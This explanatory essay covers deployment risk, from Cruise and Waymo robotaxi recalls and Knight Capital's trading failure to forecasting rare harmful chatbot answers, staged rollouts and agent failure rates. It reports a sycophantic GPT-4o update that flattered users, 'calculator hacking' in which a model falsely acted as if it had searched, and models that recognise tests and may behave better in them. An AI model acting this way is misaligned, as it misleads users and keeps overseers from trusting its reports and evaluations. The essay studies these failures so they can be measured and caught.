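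On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Cruise could already give free driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, but could charge for them only in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (CPUC, 2023). The vote therefore expanded Cruise's potential revenue more than its service area. Commissioner John Reynolds said the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

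A week later, an emergency vehicle answering a call hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light. That crash and one other led to the first cut in Cruise's fleet, KQED reported in *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. On August 18, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues a separate permit for the vehicles, asked Cruise to halve its active fleet until the DMV finished investigating. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

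At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran the pedestrian over before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, with the pedestrian still underneath. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph. The DMV also found that Cruise's staff did not mention this second movement when they met with officials the next day, and that the video they showed ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

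On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation as reasons, and still allows tests with a safety driver. Two days later Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet. After three weeks of searching its driving records and running simulations, it had concluded that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated November 2, covers 950 vehicles and gives the share with the defect as 100%. Another *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), for a recall in April, covers 300 vehicles and also gives the share with the defect as 100%.

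On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's taxis.

### What halving the fleet could change

Nobody had found the fault in August, when the DMV was deciding how many cars to allow. Halving the miles driven halves both the rides and the expected crashes, even when a hidden fault causes the crashes only in a rare situation. If the full fleet had driven 40,000 miles a day over the 45 days from August 18 to October 2, Cruise's estimate implies a 1.8% to 16% chance that the fault would have caused at least one serious collision. With half the fleet, the chance would have been 0.9% to 8.6%.

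Halving the fleet could not make any remaining car safer, because each one still had the fault. Nor could it limit the consequences to the car that crashed, because once the fault was discovered, no part of the fleet was safe to keep running. The cut also doubled the expected time before the fault appeared.

More road testing was unlikely to help either. By the rule of three, ruling out a fault this rare would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision. In a larger fleet, the fault would still have occurred repeatedly. At the same rate, it would cause between 3 and 27 such collisions over the 271.3 million miles in Waymo's record.

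The number of crashes is a poor guide to whether a growing fleet is getting more dangerous. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while crashes per million miles fell. A cap on fleet size limits total crashes without lowering the rate per mile.

### Ten expected failures, spread out or all at once

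Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system for a year. In one case, each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing. In the other, there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes all 1,000 fail together, which is called a common-cause failure, and a 99% chance that none fails.

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.996% | 1% |
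| Chance of 25 or more | under 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected loss if each failure costs $1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss if n failures cost n² × $1 million | $110 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss if any failure at all costs $100 million | $100 million | $1 million |

If losses are proportional to the number of failures, and the company can afford the worst case, it doesn't matter whether failures are shared or independent. If losses grow faster than that, a shared flaw is much worse. A single stalled taxi is a nuisance, but hundreds stalled at once can block the streets that fire engines need. Even a small shared component then accounts for most of the expected loss. If only a tenth of each copy's 1% risk comes from a shared flaw, the expected loss under the squared rule is still about $1.1 billion, ten times the figure for independent failures.

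The last row reverses the ranking. A company that would not survive its first failure should prefer the version in which failures happen together, as with an uncertain hazard.

Cutting the fleet to 500 copies halves the expected number of failures in both versions, but hardly changes the chance of at least one failure. That chance falls from 99.996% to 99.3% if failures are independent, and stays at 1% if all copies fail together. But a joint failure would involve half as many copies, which reduces the expected loss from it by three-quarters under the squared rule.

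Cruise faced the disadvantages of both shared and independent failures. Every car had the same flaw, but each had to be in a rare accident to trigger it, so the collisions would have happened one at a time. The first was enough to stop the service everywhere.

### Knight Capital and the time it takes to stop

So far the cost of a failure has been a fixed number. Often it depends on how many copies are affected and how long they keep running, so that

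cost = copies affected × loss per copy per minute × minutes until they stop.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in this way on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function, out of use since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. The old function no longer kept count of completed trades, so it kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. The system made 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders.

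Knight's fault began on one server and spread when staff tried to repair it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old function then started on those servers too. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but the trading program that used it began only on August 1, so the staged installation did not reveal the fault.

Two simple measures could have prevented the failure or shortened it. In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic stop enforced it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together, so at the average pace they would have passed the limit within a second.

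Srivastava and Sah (2026) reanalyze the case in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, using a formula much like the one in Srivastava's *R-BED*. They set the formula's expected loss to the actual loss, $440 million. Using a 0.9 probability that a technical failure does harm and $500 million for the size of the harm, they conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing.

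This calculation is mistaken because it treats a loss that has happened as an expected loss. Even if Knight's updates went wrong only once in a hundred times, the loss on the bad day would have been just as large. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, the same calculation gives a probability of 102%. Srivastava and Sah also reuse 0.9, their score for how automated the system was, as the probability of harm, without evidence that the two are equal.

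The error in the chance of failure changes how much a safeguard is worth. Srivastava and Sah assume that closer oversight would cut the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. With a 98% chance of failure, that saves about $368 million per deployment. With a 1% chance, it saves $3.75 million, which is within the $1 million to $5 million a year that they expect oversight to cost. The proportional reduction is 83% in both cases, but that figure comes entirely from the assumed 0.15.

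Srivastava and Sah also keep the harm at $500 million when they add a switch that stops trading after five minutes, but such a switch would mostly shrink the loss rather than prevent it. If losses had built up evenly, five minutes would have cost about $51 million. Their estimate of $74 million is close, but it is an average of a probable loss of nothing and an improbable loss of $500 million. Knight could probably have survived a certain loss of $51 million, whereas the actual loss nearly bankrupted it. Losses probably did not build up evenly, since the attempted repair made things worse, so an early stop may have been worth even more.

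Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that another of their assumptions is weak: that automation does not affect the chance of a technical failure. Knight may have tested less because the system ran by itself. They also leave open how the size of the harm varies with automation. Their broader recommendation, to spend on stopping failures once they start as well as on preventing them, doesn't depend on the numbers.

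### Waymo's fleet-wide recalls

Cruise's cars kept driving for 24 days after the October collision, or 22 days in California. Waymo has been much faster in at least one case. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, four times as many as Cruise's, and all of them had the defect, as in Cruise's recall.

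The operator of a driverless fleet can change every car at once, which limits how long a known fault does harm, though the change may not work.

| Fault | Vehicles recalled | First response | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | About 3,000 | Software update, complete by November 2025 | Most reported incidents came after the update |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Restrictions on April 20, 2026 | Pause in Georgia and Texas in May over flooded streets |
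| Entering freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Freeway pause in May 2026, recall in June | Return in July, new incidents by November |

Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* covers the school-bus update, which federal investigators are now reviewing. CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the flooding and the construction zones, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives the date of the return to freeways.

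On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on Route 101. Three mistakes at one site would be extremely unlikely if each car's mistakes were rare and independent, but they are much less surprising when the cars run the same software and encounter the same cones. The cars shared the trigger as well as the flaw, as they did when Waymo's taxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

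The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on November 11 but let it continue on surface streets. This limit was better targeted than the fleet cut it had asked of Cruise. Halving a fleet removes half the risk from a fault but also half the rides, while the freeway ban removes all the risk from freeway construction zones and only the freeway rides. The DMV could target the ban because it knew where the fault did harm. In August 2023 it did not know what was wrong with Cruise's cars, and no limit on where they drove could have kept them away from pedestrians lying in the road.

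Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets. On November 19 it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. It had finished the update for intersections but was still working on the one for freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

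### Who bore the cost

The pedestrian suffered the direct harm of the Cruise collision. The federal regulator, NHTSA, later reviewed 2,759 reports on Cruise's cars and found five collisions with pedestrians, of which three caused injuries and none was fatal (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

The company's loss was far larger in money, though nobody can say exactly how large. General Motors (GM) and other investors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024). Cruise had spent much of that before the collision and would have spent it anyway, so the loss should be measured by the value of the future service that the collision destroyed. GM (2024) attributed its exit to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so it might have left the business without the collision. But Cruise lost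 time during the suspension while its competitors grew. The missing video probably added to the loss, since the DMV cited it as a separate ground for the suspension.

Cruise stood to lose more from a collision than the direct harm it caused, whereas firms often bear less than the full social cost of their failures and so have too little reason to be careful. Suppose a collision of this kind does $10 million of direct harm and also ends a business worth $1 billion. At Cruise's estimated frequency, the direct harm averages between 10 cents and $1 per mile. The lost business averages between $10 and $100 per mile, more than a taxi usually earns per mile. The fault could be repaired with a software update, so if Cruise had known about it before October 2, grounding the fleet until the update was ready would have been in the company's own interest.

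## Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users: forecasting and testing for rare harmful answers

Cruise's full fleet, driving 40,000 miles a day, would have taken at least eight months, on average, to encounter its hidden fault once. Rare faults appear much sooner in widely used chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so even if each got only one answer a week, a fault that spoils one answer in 10 million would occur about 80 times a week. Developers can't read enough answers before release to be sure of finding a fault that rare. They can try to forecast its frequency from near-failures, or release the chatbot to a few users first and watch what happens.

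### People in distress and answers that fail them

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated what percentage of its users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people. The last two columns compare an updated GPT-5 with the August 2025 version. The final column is calculated from OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult test conversations.

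| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People a week | Fall in undesired answers, real use | Fall in undesired answers, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 94% |

These are counts of people in distress, and most of them may have received good answers. The number of failures is the number of such conversations times the share that ChatGPT answers badly. OpenAI published how much that share fell in real use, but not the share itself. Its test scores can't be used instead, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The updated model gave undesired answers in 9% of the hard conversations about suicide, but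 applying that rate to 1.2 million people a week, which gives 108,000, would not be a reliable estimate of failures. As the table shows, the hard test is also an imprecise guide to the size of an improvement.

The counts are uncertain because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million people in the second row would be false alarms. Cases that the system misses would push the true number up. The weekly figures also can't be added up to get a yearly total, because the 1.2 million could be the same people every week or as many as 62 million different people over a year.

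Still, a 65% fall in undesired answers is a large gain at this scale, and unlike reducing exposure, it doesn't deprive users of any good answers.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, measures this using each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one answer to the query shows the harmful behavior. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer.

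Two measures of risk follow for a deployment with n queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest of the n elicitation probabilities. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues forecast both from a much smaller test. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that at the top of many distributions the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

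ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so −ln n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The scores for these two probability thresholds are −2.63 and −2.22. The line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52, and extending it gives the last three rows of the table.

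| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Probability of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.73 | 6.5% |

Every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, so the probability p rises by a smaller factor each time and never reaches one. If p had kept rising a hundredfold with each tenfold increase, as it did between 100 and 1,000 queries, the forecast would have reached one at 100,000 queries.

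The same line gives the hazard per query, which is the average of p over all queries. If the line holds at every scale, that average is about 1.3 in a million, and 100,000 queries have a 12% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, much higher than the 1.7% for the worst query alone. Even so, the worst one in 1,000 queries cause more than 90% of harmful answers. A test of 1,000 queries would contain about one of them, so its average is a poor estimate of the hazard, and the forecast has to come from the shape of the tail.

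### How accurate the forecasts are

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that older Claude models from Anthropic would answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they used a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries determine its forecast for extreme ones.

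| Measure | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Average error, share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Underestimates of worst-query risk | 34% of forecasts | 72% |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. An operator relying on a single forecast should worry about those misses, especially the underestimates. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for useful instructions, the average error was a factor of 1.5. The probabilities there were higher, which leaves less room for large errors when they are measured as factors.

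The forecast is sensitive to chance because it depends on ten queries. In the worked example, if the worst test query had a probability of two in 10,000 instead of one, the forecast at 100,000 queries would be 3.9% instead of 1.7%. Fitting all ten points would reduce this effect but not remove it. The experiments also forecast to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to the billions that popular models answer every day means going to at least a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but could not check this.

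Their method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. This may hold for ordinary users, whose past conversations can supply the test queries, but it is a poor assumption for attackers, who change their queries when the model refuses. New capabilities can also lead ordinary users to ask for new things.

Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a game in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts and underestimates the worst case.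 On real users' prompts marked as toxic, the forecast also underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word, for all eleven models tested. Random noise in the fit usually makes forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates.

If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better way of fitting the line won't improve the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model until the line fits. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. Training against a risk score can make the score misleading, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. They found no such leaks in 8,064 longer replies from a trained model, but they have tried the method only on small models.

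### Measuring a small probability with few samples

Jones and colleagues mostly used a fixed harmful sentence because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. If a model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times, it takes 10,000 samples, on average, to get one harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations toward harmful answers, sample from that version, and give less weight to answers that the unsafe version is more likely to produce than the original.

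Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. A typical harmful answer from the unsafe version then counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. If 250 of 500 samples are harmful, their weights total 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples.

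Sampling a model repeatedly can reveal harmful answers that a single answer per query misses. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful queries. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, at least one was harmful for 74%. The wording of a query matters just as much. For one query about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from this model was about one in 10 million, but it rose to 28% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A test that uses only one wording of each query can therefore miss most of the risk.

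This work supplies the accurate elicitation probabilities that the method of Jones and colleagues needs for each test query. It provides less evidence about extrapolation. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the worst-case risk on unseen queries, but these were rewordings from the same collection and only about 2.3 times as numerous as the test queries. Their method also needs access to the model's internals and an automated judge that recognizes harm. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts other sampling methods from statistical physics to the same problem, though its experiments concern the readability of children's stories rather than safety.

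### Forecasts checked against real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave with how often they did after release. To make the forecasts, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

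The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which is when a forecast is most useful, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

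The rates also changed after release. For the median category, they varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the model during that time. A forecast that was accurate on release day may therefore be out of date a month later.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it, and simulated conversations are harder to recognize as tests than handmade ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of handmade tests as tests, and only about 5% of real conversations. It labeled simulated conversations as tests at nearly the same rate as real ones. But a simulation can still miss very rare failures, since one that occurs in one of 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

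### Releasing in stages

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30 million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one in 10 million answers. The developer can collect these answers from real users through a staged rollout, which releases a new model to a small share of users first. The table uses this failure rate and assumes that the service gives a billion answers a day. The last column also assumes that the developer takes a day to recognize the first failure and withdraw the model.

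| Share of answers from the new model | Time to a 95% chance of a failure | Expected failures in that time | Expected failures during the day of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 days | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 3 days | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 3 | 10 |
| 100% | 43 minutes | 3 | 100 |

A smaller first stage reduces the number of failures that occur between discovering a problem and withdrawing the system. It does not reduce the number of failures needed to discover the problem, because discovery depends on total exposure. Staging is therefore most valuable when the developer responds slowly or the harm cannot be undone. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends a limited release even after a system has passed its tests, and points out that restoring the old version does not reverse what the new one did in the outside world.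 The drawback of staging is that most users wait for an improvement, which may not be worthwhile if withdrawal takes a minute and the failure is minor.

The calculation also assumes that somebody recognizes each failure. If users report only one failure in ten, the first stage has to last ten times as long, with 30 expected failures, to give the same chance of a report. Other harms, such as users being in distress, also happen with the old version, so the developer has to compare users of the new version with a group that still uses the old one. If one conversation in 1,000 shows a certain kind of distress, the developer needs about 1.6 million conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. A large chatbot can have that many in a day.

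### Harms that take weeks to appear

So far an answer to a new user has counted the same as an answer to someone in their tenth week of daily use. Some harms only build up over time, such as coming to rely on a chatbot in place of friends. Suppose a harm cannot appear until a person has used the chatbot for L days, and then affects a share g of users each day. A trial with N users that lasts T days will produce

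gN(T − L)

expected cases if T is greater than L, and none otherwise.

Suppose a harm can occur only after someone has used the system for L = 21 days, and each user's daily risk from then on is g = one in a million. A trial with 10 million users for 3 days and a trial with a million users for 30 days both provide 30 million user-days. The longer trial would produce nine cases on average, while the shorter one would produce none, even with a billion users. Adding users can substitute for a longer trial only when the risk does not depend on how long each person has been using the system.

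A developer who releases such a chatbot to 500 million people at once will see nothing wrong for three weeks, then 500 cases of harm a day. If a million people start six weeks before everyone else, about 21 cases will appear among them before the general release. The early group doesn't have to be very large, but its head start must be longer than the harm takes to develop. The developer also needs to follow up with people who stop using the chatbot, since those it harms may be among the first to leave.

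The length of a conversation also matters. OpenAI created a separate test of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, and estimated that its October 2025 models were more than 95% reliable on it. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one answer at a time in their simulations. They found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but that result applies to the misbehavior they counted, not to changes in a user over months.

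### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it started returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

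In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that its automated tests of the update generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have encouraged the flattery. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of ratings. With more users, OpenAI would have measured approval more precisely, but it would still have made the mistake of treating approval as evidence of a good answer.

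The full release exposed the problem within two days because it brought in other evidence, including users' complaints. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that the story was already attracting journalists when OpenAI published its explanation. The behavior was common and easy to notice, so a stage of one or two weeks with 1% of users, about 5 million people, might well have exposed it too if OpenAI had read what those users wrote as well as counting their ratings. OpenAI rolled out to everyone within about a day, which left little time for that.

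OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can rate an answer within seconds, long before learning whether the advice was good. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, which limited any harm that builds up slowly, but also makes it impossible to tell from this episode how much harm months of such flattery would do.

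Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them well and the trial results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. Such a trial could reveal harms that develop slowly if it lasted long enough, but OpenAI did not set a length, and volunteers may not resemble the people most at risk. In October 2025, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. These tests can check how a model answers someone who already seems dependent on it, but finding out how many people become dependent requires following users for as long as dependence takes to develop.

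## Agents that run for hours: how long to go between checks

A chatbot's user usually reads each answer before asking for another, but an AI agent can work for hours without anybody looking, and an early mistake can keep doing damage until somebody notices. The agent's operator therefore has to decide how long each copy may run between checks, as well as how many copies to run. The right interval between checks depends on the hazard within a single run, and most of the evidence about that hazard comes from tests of whether agents finish their tasks.

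### A constant rate of failure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared how often agents completed tasks with how long the same tasks took people. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The agent itself may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

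In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate λ per hour of task length, measured by the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then exp(−λt), and its 50% horizon is a half-life. We would expect this if a long task consists of many small steps and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

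The horizon for any other success rate p follows from setting exp(−λt) equal to p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, agents' 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after their 50% horizon did.

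Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two, but it didn't fit human results. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard therefore predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

### Evidence that the hazard falls

The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ). The scale s sets how long runs last. The hazard is constant if the shape κ is 1, falls as the run continues if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. At κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the length of the run doubles.

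In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below one for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. It was typically about 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. An agent with a falling hazard does better than Ord's constant-hazard model predicted on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones.

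The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a third reading, which treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of A completes a task of length t with probability A/(A + t). The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Length as difficulty |
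|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 58 seconds |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so this agent's 80% horizon would be between 2.7 and 4 hours. That is evidence against a constant hazard, but it doesn't favor either of the other two curves. They also warn that their data are insufficient for confident estimates at success rates as high as 95%. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". An operator who needs 99% reliability therefore can't work out the 99% horizon by extrapolating from the 50% horizon.

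### Falling hazards and mixed tasks

The hazard can also appear to fall when it is constant in every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 1 per hour and half have a hazard of 0.1. The average hazard starts at 0.55. After three hours, most of the runs still going are on the easier tasks, so the average falls to 0.16, although no agent has become more reliable. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no Weibull or METR-style curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

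Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. If a task has a constant hazard λ, two runs of length t both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), the same as the chance that one run of length 2t succeeds. This also holds on average over many tasks if the mix of hazards is the same at every length. So if the hazard is constant, agents should succeed on both runs of a one-hour task as often as they succeed on a single run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a run, with κ = 0.6, the equivalent single task should be about 3.2 hours long, and if the hazard rises, it should be shorter than two hours.

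In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the interval lay entirely on the rising side for all five of the most capable models in the older of two data sets, and for three of the five in the newer one. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed people doing, this was true of none of the ten models.

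The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore weak. The same results could also appear if a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao concludes that settling this would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

Whether it helps to restart an agent at a check depends on why its hazard changes as it runs. If the hazard falls because the agent learns about the task as it works, replacing it with a fresh copy loses that benefit. If the hazard rises because errors and clutter accumulate, a fresh copy helps. If the hazard changes because the tasks are mixed, a restart doesn't affect it.

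### What METR's measurements leave out

METR's figures also depend on its choice of tasks. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set (METR, 2026), which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. At the new pace, the change to GPT-5's estimate equals about 12 weeks of progress. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, doesn't include some models, so an operator may have no figure for the one it uses.

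METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal's second-hand account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), reports horizons of about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months, but weaker results on work that calls for judgment. Progress on real work may be slower. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

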